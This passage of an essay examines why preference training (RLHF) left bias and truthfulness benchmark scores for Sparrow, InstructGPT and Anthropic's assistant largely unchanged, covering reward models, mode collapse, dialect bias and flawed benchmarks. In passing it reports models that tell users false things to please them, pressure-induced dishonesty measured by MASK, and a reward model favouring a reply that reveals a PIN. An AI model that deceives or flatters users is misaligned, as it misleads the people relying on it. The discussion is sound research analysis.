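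DeepMind trained reward models on the choices between replies, and a separate network on the verdicts about rules to estimate the probability that a conversation breaks a given rule. Reinforcement learning then rewarded replies that scored well on both, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Raters preferred the resulting model to Chinchilla guided only by a prompt. The best version also picks the highest-scoring of eight candidate replies, and raters trying to make it break a particular rule succeeded in only 8% of conversations.

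Glaese and colleagues then measured bias with BBQ and with Winogender and Winobias, two similar tests of pronouns and occupations. The bias score is the share of answers that fit a stereotype minus the share that go against it, so 0 is an even balance and 1 means every answer fits the stereotype. For BBQ questions that leave out the facts needed to answer, they multiplied this score by the model's error rate, because a model that usually replies "I don't know" does less harm.

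| Test | Prompted Chinchilla | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, questions with missing facts | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Winogender | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Winobias, harder sentences | about 0.36 | about 0.36 |

The BBQ score rose in 10 of 11 categories, with larger increases for physical appearance, disability and age among others.

Glaese and colleagues explain how a model could follow its rules better and still score worse on bias by distinguishing two kinds of harm. A person can identify an instance harm from a single example, such as the statement that women don't make good scientists. A distributional harm depends on the model's behavior across many answers, such as rarely mentioning women when users ask about notable scientists. Sparrow's rules address only instance harms, and the researchers say their methods are limited to those that raters can detect without much help.

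They also looked for another kind of distributional harm, in which a model answers factual questions about some groups less accurately than questions about others. Web search raised accuracy for every group on the largest set of questions. But across the three sets, it created some links between accuracy and gender, country or occupation and removed others.

### Why Sparrow's scores rose

Lack of data is one possible explanation. To protect raters from upsetting material, DeepMind collected fewer ratings for its more sensitive rules. It had 546 for the stereotype rule, compared with 4,302 for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions. Training did not reduce how often the model broke the stereotype rule when raters tried to make it do so, and Glaese and colleagues suggest the small amount of data contributed.

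The amount of data can't be the whole reason. The researchers report that training failed for the rule against medical advice, which had 1,168 ratings, but they don't report this for the rules against threats and sexual aggression, which had even fewer ratings than the stereotype rule (517 and 284). More importantly, raters applied the stereotype rule to one conversation at a time. More ratings might have taught Sparrow to avoid stereotyped statements, but they could have changed the balance across many answers only if the model generalized from avoiding those statements.

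A better explanation for the BBQ result is that Sparrow became more willing to guess. On the questions with missing facts, where "I don't know" is correct, accuracy fell from 87% to 65%, so the model named a person in 35% of its answers instead of 13%. Dividing the bias scores by these error rates shows how strongly the guesses leaned toward stereotypes, which was about 0.38 before training and 0.29 after. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages over many categories, but the lean does not appear to have grown and, if anything, fell slightly. Per 1,000 questions, stereotyped guesses became about two and a half times as common, rising from about 90 to 225, while opposite guesses rose from about 40 to 125.

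This makes BBQ a less clear example of invisible bias than it first appears, because a single answer hides only the direction of the model's guesses. If a story does not reveal who was hearing impaired, a reply that names the grandfather is an unsupported claim, and a careful rater could mark it down. Raters may well have preferred it to a refusal to guess, since Hosking and colleagues found that people penalize refusals more than any other fault.

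The BBQ figures also don't describe Sparrow in ordinary use. With the standard dialogue prompt, the model declined every BBQ question, so the researchers added five correctly answered examples to get it to choose an answer.

Guessing can't explain the rise on Winogender, which has no "I don't know" option. The score is the gap in accuracy between questions whose correct answer fits a stereotype and those whose correct answer goes against one, and it grew from 6 to 10 points. Glaese and colleagues call this increase slight. The Winobias score did not change, InstructGPT's Winogender score had barely changed, and Winogender is itself a flawed test. Sparrow had also gone through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so ratings may not have caused all of the change. The results are good evidence that rules and ratings did not reduce this kind of bias, but weaker evidence that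 they increased it.

### How training can sharpen a majority pattern

If raters do not care whether the mechanic is a man or a woman, the simplest expectation is that training does not change the proportions. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, in the exact solution of the training objective, two kinds of story with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the starting model, so a model that began with 95 male mechanics ends with 95. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the starting model's bias carries over even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

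Raters are rarely indifferent to the last decimal place, however, and training amplifies even slight preferences. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that if a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, training multiplies the odds of that answer by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). With β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, an 80% majority produces the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time. InstructGPT's β of 0.02 makes the exponent 50. Applied to the mechanic, the formula gives:

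| Raters' choice between a man's and a woman's story | Stories about men after training |
|---|---|
| 51% choose the man's | 99.3% |
| No preference | 95% |
| 51.5% choose the woman's | 49% |
| 53% choose the woman's | 4.5% |

Raters who wanted to correct the skew would have to favor women in just under 51.5% of comparisons. At 53%, they would replace it with an equally large skew in the other direction. No group of raters could be that precise, and no reward model that predicts their choices about 72% of the time could reliably reproduce such a preference. Real shifts would be smaller because actual training stops short of the exact solution, but ratings of single answers are still a poor way to set proportions.

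Raters can also slightly prefer the majority pattern without having any opinion about gender. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people favor text that seems familiar. They calculated the probability of each answer in 6,874 pairs that raters had judged equally correct, using two language models without preference training. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. If the reward includes a bonus of α times the log-probability of the text, training raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. An exponent of 2, for example, turns an 80/20 split into 94/6.

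Zhang and colleagues estimate α at 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other, which would make the exponent very large at InstructGPT's β. But those estimates use the average log-probability per token, and the mechanic's gender affects only a few words of a story, so it barely changes this average. The effect on the proportion of men could therefore be small, even though the general preference for familiar text is well supported.

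The learning process can favor the majority even when rewards are exactly equal. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze an idealized model that chooses among a few outcomes and learns from reward alone. For two outcomes i and j with probabilities p_i and p_j, they show that

d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j,

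where t is training time and a is the amount by which an outcome's reward exceeds the current average. An outcome the model already produces often gets a larger update.

If 60% of a model's stories are good ones about a man, 20% are good ones about a woman, and 20% are bad, and good stories earn 1 while bad ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.8. Each good story beats that average by 0.2. The update is therefore 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for good stories about men and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for good stories about women, which widens the ratio between the two. By the time only 1% of stories are bad, the equation gives about 90% good stories about men and 9% about women. The ratio has grown from 3 to 1 to about 10 to 1, although both kinds of good story earned the same reward.

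Sinha and colleagues call such a collapse inevitable, which is too strong for this case. If every story earns the same reward, a is zero and nothing changes. Their equation also leaves out the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and that penalty pulls the ratio back toward its original value. How far a real model moves depends on the size of the penalty and on when the developers stop training.

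Experiments show models becoming repetitive. Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on preference data from Anthropic's 2022 work, using direct preference optimization, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. When asked for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, the model often repeated the doctor's name, gender and relationship to the patient. In both stories they print, Dr. Amelia cares for her father. A version trained on the same data with more weight on variety wrote more varied stories, so the training objective was at least partly responsible for the repetition.

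Dr. Amelia is a woman, so this example also shows that a pattern strengthened by training need not match the usual stereotype. Training can make answers less varied by moving them toward a stereotype or away from it, and it increases stereotyping only where the favored pattern is already stereotyped.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when the prompt asked them to choose evenly among the options. It traces this to the training that follows pretraining. But further training does not always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can make them either more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

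### Reward models that are not neutral

In the mechanic example the reward is the same for both groups, but studies of actual reward models have found cases where it differs, most clearly for dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and sound patterns. It used 1,843 prompts with pairs of answers, translated by software from mainstream American English, to check whether the models still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. One model correctly favored a refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but favored an answer that revealed a PIN when the same question was in African American Language.

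All 17 models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, they preferred replies in mainstream English. Training a chatbot on such a reward would steer it away from the user's dialect.

The translations may explain some of this, because speakers had rated one translation tool's output as only moderately natural. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six models favored mainstream English, nine favored African American Language and two showed no significant preference. Most of those texts were social media posts without prompts, which reward models do not normally score. Mire and colleagues suggest that the models lose accuracy partly because the dialect rarely appears in preference data.

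A rater can see dialect in a single answer, unlike the proportion of mechanics a model describes as male. A rater who prefers the version in the mainstream dialect may believe that it is simply clearer, and each such choice looks reasonable by itself. The pattern appears only when someone compares scores over many matched pairs. This kind of bias is therefore harder to catch than an insult, which any rater would notice, but easier than a skew in proportions, which no rater could. Reinforcement learning would amplify it like any other consistent preference.

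There is less evidence about other groups. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, had eight reward models score 2,000 expert-written research abstracts from each of eight academic fields. Every model's average scores differed significantly between fields. But the groups are academics such as physicists and economists, and the test assumes that abstracts from all fields deserve the same score, so it provides little evidence about bias by race or gender. Other researchers have begun to add fairness constraints to reward-model training, as in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026).

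### Slurs and stereotypes that raters can see

However, a good deal of bias is visible in a single answer. Raters can recognize a slur, or a claim that one nationality is lazy, and mark the answer down. The argument from the mechanic example therefore covers only part of what people mean by bias.

Sparrow strengthens the objection. Its raters were looking for stereotyped statements, which they could see, and training still did not make such statements harder to elicit. The difficulty of seeing unfairness in a single answer can't explain that result. Besides the shortage of data, Glaese and colleagues suggest that Sparrow found stereotyped opinions on the web and repeated them. They add that many of the people who chose between replies had never worked with the rules, and so may have chosen replies that broke them. These are problems with data and instructions that a developer could fix.

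A narrower version of the rating account still holds. It predicts that preference training can reduce bias that a rater recognizes in a single answer, while leaving or strengthening bias that appears only across many answers. This fits the finding by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic that their assistant wrote more positively about every group, but differences between the groups remained. Mire and colleagues also cite evidence that such training can hide racial bias on the surface while covert forms persist.

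The narrower form of this account also fits the 2022 bias scores, because Winogender, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ measure bias across many items rather than counting slurs. But the fit is fairly weak evidence, because the account can explain both unchanged and higher scores. Indifferent raters would leave the scores unchanged, as with InstructGPT, while raters' slight preferences or uneven updates would raise them, as with Sparrow on Winogender. A clear fall in a distributional bias after training on ordinary ratings of single answers would count against the account, provided nothing else in the training explained the fall.

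## Second account: the benchmarks did not measure the models' behavior

According to the benchmark account, the test scores are a poor measure of the models' behavior. The rating account instead accepts the scores and tries to explain why training on human ratings did not improve them. The main issue in the benchmark account is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. The weak form of the account claims only that the scores reveal little about how the models' behavior changed. The strong form adds that behavior improved and the tests did not detect the improvement.

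### How OpenAI scored bias

For each pair of sentences in Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, Ouyang and colleagues took the probability that a model gave to each whole sentence and rescaled the two so that they added up to 1. If p is the rescaled probability of one sentence, the pair's score is its entropy in bits:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy measures uncertainty, and it is 1 when the model splits its probability evenly between the two sentences in a pair and 0 when it puts all of it on one. OpenAI averaged the entropy over all pairs and treated a higher average as less bias.

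If a model gives 90% probability to the sentence with the male mechanic and 10% to the one with the female mechanic, its score is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.47 bits. Swapping the two percentages gives the same score, because the formula does not depend on which sentence gets which probability. The score therefore measures how confidently the model prefers one sentence, but not whether that preference fits a stereotype.

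The *CrowS-Pairs* paper had proposed a different score, the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability. The ideal score is 50%. Three hypothetical models show how far the two scores can diverge.

| Model's preference | Entropy (ideal 1) | Original score (ideal 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 for the stereotype in every pair | 0.47 | 100% |
| 90/10 for the stereotype in half the pairs, 90/10 against it in the rest | 0.47 | 50% |
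| 60/40 for the stereotype in every pair | 0.97 | 100% |

A model that leans slightly toward the stereotype every time is almost unbiased when measured by entropy, while one that leans strongly toward it half the time and strongly against it the other half is badly biased. The original score ranks the two models in the opposite order, but it is also flawed because it ignores how strong each preference is.

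The original score also corrects for how common the words are. It compares the probabilities of the words that both sentences share, given the words that identify the group, so a common name has no advantage over a rare one. OpenAI's version does not correct for this. If Carl were nine times as common as Jerome in the training text, and a model treated men with the two names alike, the pair would still get a 90/10 split and a score of 0.47.

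OpenAI had a practical reason to change the score. The original is for masked language models, which fill in a missing word using the text on both sides. Nangia, Vania and colleagues knew of no tractable way to calculate it reliably for models that write from left to right, as GPT-3 does. Their results also offer some support for entropy as a rough substitute. Of the three masked models they tested, those that preferred stereotyped sentences more often were also more confident when they did so. But three models are too few to show that confidence and stereotyping generally rise together.

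### Why the score ended where it began

OpenAI published scores for four versions of the largest model. The table gives the scores for the sentences with no instruction in front of them. Each split is the one that would produce the same average entropy if it applied to every item.

| 175-billion-parameter model | CrowS-Pairs | Same as a split of | Winogender | Same as a split of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
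| GPT-3 | 0.410 | 92/8 | 0.735 | 79/21 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.241 | 96/4 | 0.503 | 89/11 |
| RLHF | 0.326 | 94/6 | 0.618 | 85/15 |
| RLHF with pretraining text mixed in (InstructGPT) | 0.413 | 92/8 | 0.737 | 79/21 |

GPT-3 and InstructGPT have almost the same score, but the two versions between them scored as more biased. Supervised fine-tuning and ordinary RLHF both made the model more confident, which this measure counts as more bias. The score returned to GPT-3's level only when OpenAI mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning.

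The RLHF model started from a different supervised model than the one in the table, so its higher score doesn't show that reinforcement learning reduced confidence. The model in the table had gone through the example answers 16 times, although it began to overfit after one pass, and overfitting tends to make a model overconfident. The model used to start reinforcement learning had gone through the examples only twice, with some pretraining text mixed in.

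Ouyang and colleagues do not explain why the score came back, but the training objective suggests a reason. Mixing in pretraining text adds a term to the objective, equal to 27.8 times the log-probability the model gives to samples of that text. This term is highest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If one kind of name fills a position 92% of the time on the web, a model that has drifted to 96% can raise the term by moving back to 92%. GPT-3 was trained to maximize the same log-probability, so the term moves the model back toward GPT-3's probabilities. The test sentences also look more like web text than like a customer's request, so the term should affect them strongly.

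Two further results fit this inference. If the added text restores GPT-3's probabilities, InstructGPT should match GPT-3 at every model size, and it is within 0.01 of GPT-3 on both tests at all three sizes. The effect should also weaken when an instruction makes the input look like a request. With the respectful instruction, the added text restored nothing on CrowS-Pairs, where GPT-3 scored 0.362, the RLHF model 0.270 and InstructGPT 0.243, and it closed a little over 60% of the gap on Winogender.

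This makes InstructGPT's bias scores weaker evidence for the rating account. Raters' indifference could have explained the scores if training had not changed the model's probabilities, but fine-tuning did change them. OpenAI then undid the change for an unrelated reason, to protect the model's results on standard tests.

### Opposite instructions, similar scores

If a bias benchmark is valid, telling a model to be unbiased should improve its score, and telling it to be biased should worsen it. OpenAI tried both, asking the model in one instruction to complete the sentence in a "polite, respectful, and unbiased manner" and in the other to use "maximally biased and offensive language".

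| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | No instruction | Respectful | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender entropy | 0.737 | 0.696 | 0.690 |
| CrowS-Pairs entropy | 0.413 | 0.243 | 0.205 |
| Average toxicity of its continuations | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

On the toxicity test, where the model wrote its own text, the biased instruction produced twice the score of the respectful one, so the model was clearly responding to the difference between them. Yet both instructions lowered the entropy, and on Winogender they lowered it by almost the same amount.

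Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pattern of the bias is unclear, and that instructed models seem more certain of their choices whether or not those choices are stereotyped. This reading is plausible, but entropy can't confirm it, because a model that became more stereotyped when told to be respectful would produce the same numbers. Counting how often the models preferred the stereotyped sentence would distinguish the two possibilities, but the published results contain only the entropies.

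### Sentences an assistant would not write

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues had a different problem measuring gender bias. They wanted to compare the probabilities of male and female words after beginnings such as "The CEO was a". Their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the original models to continue with any gendered word. "The CEO was a father" is an odd sentence for an assistant to write, and the ratio between two very small probabilities can be mostly noise. The researchers concluded that such measurements were unlikely to represent the text the models generate.

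They therefore turned the sentence around. The new version began "For work, the" and a gendered word such as "lady" or "gentleman", followed by "is a", and they measured the probability of each of 76 occupations. For every occupation they averaged

log( P(occupation | female word) / P(occupation | male word) )

over 12 pairs of words. The overall bias score is the average size of these 76 figures, ignoring their signs. Even in this version, the larger models gave only 2 to 8% of their probability to the listed occupations, so the test covers a small part of what they might have written.

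The RLHF models had higher bias scores than the models they started from. Bai and colleagues also attribute this to confidence. Lowering a model's sampling temperature, T, makes it favor its most likely words more strongly. The model raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The bias score uses logarithms of the probabilities, so it grows roughly in proportion to 1/T. Suppose a model is twice as likely to write "nurse" after a female word as after a male one. At T = 0.6, the ratio becomes about 2^(1/0.6), or 3.2, even though the associations the model has learned are unchanged. When the researchers ran the starting model at a temperature of about 0.6, its bias scores were quite similar to those of the RLHF model.

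The higher score reflects a real difference in what users see, because a model that writes as if at a lower temperature gives them a more one-sided set of answers, like the sharpening in the mechanic example. OpenAI's entropy measure also reflects real behavior, since a model that grows more confident in a preference that already fits a stereotype produces more stereotyped output.

Anthropic's test also has an advantage over OpenAI's, because the sign of each occupation's figure shows which gender the model associates with that occupation. The figures before and after RLHF correlated very strongly across the 76 occupations. This is better evidence than InstructGPT's entropy scores that preference training left gender associations in place, and it counts against the strong form of the benchmark account.

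Anthropic's other measurements are harder to interpret. On its shortened form of BBQ, the score was roughly the share of a model's uses of a term that were in a negative context, with 0.5 meaning no bias. Because even the models without preference training scored close to 0.5, Bai and colleagues doubted that the results supported meaningful conclusions.

A test of attitudes toward racial and religious groups used an automatic classifier to judge how positive each text was. One model described an atheist as skeptical of religious dogma and guided by reason and observation, and the classifier scored this description as almost entirely negative. The low scores for atheists may therefore come partly from the classifier.

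### Faulty items and harmless rewording

A benchmark needs sound test items as well as a good scoring rule. In 2021, Blodgett and colleagues examined sets of paired sentences, including CrowS-Pairs, and found problems that later researchers have largely accepted. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) cites that work for data-quality problems in CrowS-Pairs and for ambiguities and unstated assumptions in StereoSet, a similar test. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) describes considerable noise in both datasets and tries to clean them up by following Blodgett and colleagues' guidelines.

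Some faults appear in the examples printed in the *CrowS-Pairs* paper. One pair compares people "from the Middle East" with people "from the Canada". The second phrase is ungrammatical, so a model may well assign that sentence a lower probability regardless of what the model associates with Canadians. Another pair, meant to test for bias about disability, compares mentally ill people with white people and so mixes disability with race.

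Crowdworkers wrote 2,000 pairs, and the researchers removed about a quarter of them, keeping a pair if at least three of six people, including its writer, judged it valid. They argued that their items were better than StereoSet's because 80% of a sample of their pairs passed a check by crowdworkers, compared with 62% of StereoSet's. A 20% failure rate is still high for a test on which OpenAI's models differed by 0.003. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that short, isolated sentences can't capture bias that depends on context.

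Winogender's sentences are more carefully controlled, but small changes in wording can alter the results. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, rewrote them in ways that should not affect gender bias. In one sentence, an engineer tells a client that "he" must make future payments on time. The new versions might add that the client had just returned from the beach, or change "future" to "upcoming". The researchers asked several models whom the pronoun referred to, and counted how often the answer changed when "he" became "she".

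The rewording changed the scores considerably, and sometimes the ranking of the models. The model SpanBERT appeared less biased than a small version of UnifiedQA on the original sentences, but adding an adjective before the occupation, or a clause after the other person, made it appear the more biased of the two. The same change could raise one model's score and lower another's. In a second bias test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, negating the verbs shifted one model's score by 28 points.

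One likely reason is that models make mistakes unrelated to gender stereotypes. If a model tends to link "she" to the nearest person in the sentence, the original test counts this as occupational bias. Selvam and colleagues studied small models with a pronoun-resolution score, so their figures don't apply to OpenAI's entropy measure. But their results make it risky to treat any one wording of Winogender as a stable measure, especially since OpenAI's version has only 120 pairs.

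### Do probabilities predict what a model writes?

A test that compares the probabilities of prepared sentences is useful only if those probabilities are related to what the model writes. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) looked for this relationship in 19 models. It measured how unequally each model treated groups on tests of its internal representations or probabilities, and then on tests of its output. If the two kinds of test measured the same bias, models that scored low on one should also score low on the other.

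For stereotypes, the comparison was between StereoSet and BOLD. In BOLD, models continue sentence beginnings from Wikipedia, and a classifier judges how stereotyped the continuations are. The correlation was −0.32 for gender, −0.18 for race and 0.10 for religion, none of them statistically significant. On this evidence, a model's preference for stereotyped sentences on StereoSet did not help predict how stereotyped its own writing was.

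The result is only limited evidence against probability-based tests. Only 12 of the 19 models were suitable for writing continuations, and with 12 models a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The two tests also covered different racial groups. When Cao and colleagues restricted the comparison to groups that appeared in both tests, the correlation for race rose from −0.18 to 0.08, still close to zero.

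Other comparisons did find a relationship. One probability-based test of word associations had a correlation of 0.73 with racial bias in hate-speech detection. Correlations improved most when both tests measured the same kind of bias. A test based on pleasant and unpleasant words had a correlation of only 0.21 with gender differences in the toxicity of the models' text, but a version with toxic words reached 0.91. With so many comparisons in one study, a few high correlations could be due to chance. They still contradict the claim that internal tests never predict behavior. It is more defensible to conclude that internal tests predict behavior when they measure the same thing as the behavioral tests.

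Delobelle and colleagues compared bias measures for masked language models and found that many were incompatible with each other and that their results depended heavily on the sentence templates and word lists. They recommended testing models on the tasks people use them for. Sparrow's BBQ scores came closer to that standard because they were based on the chatbot's own answers, and they also showed no reduction in bias.

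Tests of written text are sensitive to confidence too. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 complete five sentence beginnings 100 times each, at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0. Raising the temperature increased the share of text that the classifier judged negative from 4.6% to 15.6%. RLHF has an effect similar to lowering the temperature, so increased confidence could explain part of the more positive tone that Anthropic measured toward every group. Nobody has shown that it does, and raters' preference for friendly answers is at least as likely a cause.

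### What TruthfulQA leaves out

The benchmark account has to explain a gain in truthfulness, but the size of that gain is uncertain. The problems described earlier with TruthfulQA's automatic judge and multiple-choice version concern how researchers score the answers. TruthfulQA also counts a refusal as true, which distorts comparisons between models. The figures below are for the largest models, scored by the automatic judge. The prompt combined sample questions with an instruction to answer only when completely certain.

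| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 44% | 24% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 85% | 21% |
| RLHF | 94% | 59% |
| InstructGPT | 61% | 32% |

Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the truthfulness score, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative fell slightly, so the whole gain came from uninformative answers. It scored higher than InstructGPT on truthfulness alone, but lower when answers also had to be informative. Requiring informative answers prevents a model from scoring well by saying nothing useful, but it relies on a judge that gives higher scores to long answers.

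The table also shows the effect of mixing in pretraining text, which lowered the truthfulness score with this prompt and, by smaller amounts, with the other two prompts OpenAI tried. One would expect this if the added text makes a model write more like the web, including by repeating popular misconceptions. InstructGPT's published scores may therefore understate how much the ratings improved truthfulness, even though the automatic judge overstates the gain. Nobody has measured whether the two errors cancel out.

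Another criticism is that TruthfulQA measures truthfulness but has been cited as evidence of honesty. Bai and colleagues cited it when they wrote that RLHF significantly improved their models' honesty. Ouyang and colleagues were more careful and claimed only a gain in truthfulness. On the knuckle-cracking question, TruthfulQA gives a model that repeats the arthritis myth the same score whether it represents the myth as true, and so is honest but wrong, or represents it as false and repeats it to please the user, which is dishonest.

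Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built the MASK benchmark to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It uses neutral questions to elicit a model's beliefs, then pressures the model to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Anthropic's gain on TruthfulQA also grew with model size, so it could be a gain in accuracy alone. TruthfulQA could also miss a gain in honesty, because a model that becomes more willing to report what it knows can still fail questions whose answers it does not know.

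These criticisms limit what we can conclude from a higher TruthfulQA score, but human judges still found some improvement, and InstructGPT also made up less information on customers' closed-domain tasks. The benchmark account therefore better explains why estimates of the truthfulness gain vary so much than why the gain was small.

### Can a bad test explain the gap?

A critic of the benchmark account can object that a bad test only adds noise, which doesn't explain why approval rose while the bias score stayed the same. Even if each item measured a little real bias and a lot of random error, a large fall in bias would still have raised InstructGPT's average over 1,508 pairs.

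The objection would hold if the errors were random, but entropy has a systematic error, which more test items would not correct. A model might prefer the stereotyped sentence in 75% of pairs, always with a 90/10 split. If training removed this lean, so that the model preferred the stereotyped sentence in half the pairs, still with 90/10 splits, the original CrowS-Pairs score would fall from 75% to its ideal of 50%, but the entropy would stay at 0.47. If training also made the model more confident, with 95/5 splits, the entropy would drop to 0.29. OpenAI's measure would then show a large increase in bias, even though the model had lost its lean toward stereotypes.

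OpenAI also measured approval and bias in different settings. Raters compared answers to customers' prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so the win rate measured the behavior that training aimed to change. The bias tests used bare sentences, which resemble neither those prompts nor the answers. More than half of the customers' prompts asked the model to generate text or brainstorm, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that public language datasets do not reflect how people use their models. A gain that appeared mainly in answers to requests would raise the win rate without changing the bias score.

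The toxicity test also differs from ordinary use, because OpenAI chose its sentence beginnings evenly across levels of toxicity, which inflated the figures for every model. But the models wrote the text themselves, and human raters confirmed the classifier's main result. Measurement is therefore less doubtful for toxicity than for bias, and this account does little to explain why toxicity fell only when the models were instructed to be respectful.

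The strong form of this account requires that bias in InstructGPT's answers fell, and none of this evidence shows that it did. The signed measurements of Anthropic's assistant suggest the opposite. OpenAI collected one measure of bias in use by asking raters to mark whether an answer to a customer's prompt denigrated a protected group. Such answers were too rare to show a statistically significant difference between the models, and the raters' form did not cover milder stereotypes or a skew across many answers.

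## Third account: the models were not trained to be truthful or fair

According to the training-target account, OpenAI and Anthropic mainly asked raters to reward helpfulness and did not try to make their models truthful or fair. The rating and benchmark accounts both rest on the assumption that they did try. Much of the evidence for the training-target account comes from the developers' own papers.

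### What the developers asked raters to reward

OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled InstructGPT's training data. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, as Ouyang and colleagues put it, "this is what we really care about".

OpenAI did not train the model to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because such a model has to refuse some requests, and OpenAI had not decided which ones. Some applications carry more risk than others, so customers might need different settings. A model that learns to refuse may also refuse harmless requests. OpenAI left these decisions to later work and, in the meantime, let the model give harmful or dishonest answers when a user asked for them.

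This choice also explains why InstructGPT's toxicity depended on the instruction in the prompt, even if raters noticed insults and the toxicity test was sound.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they did not focus explicitly on honesty or truthfulness, because they thought techniques other than pure human feedback might work better. Their raters made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and about 44,000 while trying to provoke harmful answers, such as help with planning a bank robbery. Anthropic collected no separate comparisons for honesty or social bias, and it mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

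The harmlessness data show how much a separate target can matter. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting which answers raters considered less harmful. The assistant trained only for helpfulness was also far easier to provoke than the one trained on both kinds of data. Anthropic thus got harmlessness by collecting data for it. Truthfulness may be different, because harmlessness can conflict directly with helpfulness, as when a user asks for help with a robbery, whereas a true answer is usually also the more helpful one.

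Anthropic chose not to target honesty partly because it expected raters to miss falsehoods, so its reason overlaps with the rating account. In one example, the assistant explained the origin of the word "gaol" with mistakes that most readers could find only by looking the word up. Bai and colleagues comment that raters will no longer penalize errors once they become subtle enough, and that this is a reason not to rely on human feedback for honesty. OpenAI's reason, an unsettled policy on refusals, does not depend on what raters can see, so OpenAI is the better case for treating the training-target account as a separate explanation.

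### What customers asked for

Priorities matter only on prompts where truthfulness or fairness is at stake. OpenAI's contractors sorted the reward model's prompts by type. OpenAI made up the examples below to resemble real requests.

| Type of prompt | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| Open questions | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
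| Brainstorming | 11.2% | List ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career |
| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation with a sarcastic chatbot |
| Summaries | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a second-grade student |
| Closed questions | 2.6% | State the moral of a given story |
| All others | 15.5% | Translate a sentence into Spanish |

Nearly half of the prompts asked for writing such as stories and advertisements, which often has no facts to get wrong. Questions like those in TruthfulQA would fall mostly under open questions, which made up about an eighth of the prompts.

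Raters had a source to check more often than the small shares for summaries and closed questions suggest. In a separate annotation, contractors marked 19.4% of the reward model's training prompts as closed-domain, meaning that a rater could compare the answer with a source. That is nearly three times the combined share of those two types. On such prompts, InstructGPT's rate of invented content fell by half. These findings fit the training-target account and the rating account equally well.

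Prompts that raised questions of fairness were much rarer. Contractors marked 1.1% of the reward model's training prompts as asking for a moral judgment and 0.4% as containing explicit safety constraints. Among the prompts used to collect example answers, 0.9% depended on someone's identity. Answers that denigrated a protected group were too rare in the final evaluation to show a difference between the models, so raters probably saw few of them during training too.

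Training prompts with a false premise were also scarce, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why InstructGPT often accepted such premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave their own assistant another of OpenAI's prompts, "Why aren't birds real?" It said that birds are very real animals, whereas InstructGPT had answered that they are made of feathers, bones and organs and not of flesh and blood. One pair of answers is weak evidence, but it suggests that preference training does not inevitably lead a model to accept false premises.

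### Why rare differences teach a reward model little

A comparison can teach a reward model about a property only if the two answers differ in it. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of two qualities, w_h · h + w_t · t, where h measures helpfulness and t is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. If the rater prefers answer A to answer B, the training step changes the weight on truth, w_t, in proportion to

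( 1 − σ( r_A − r_B ) ) · ( t_A − t_B ).

When both answers are true or both are false, the second factor is zero, so the comparison doesn't change the weight on truth, no matter how carefully the rater chose.

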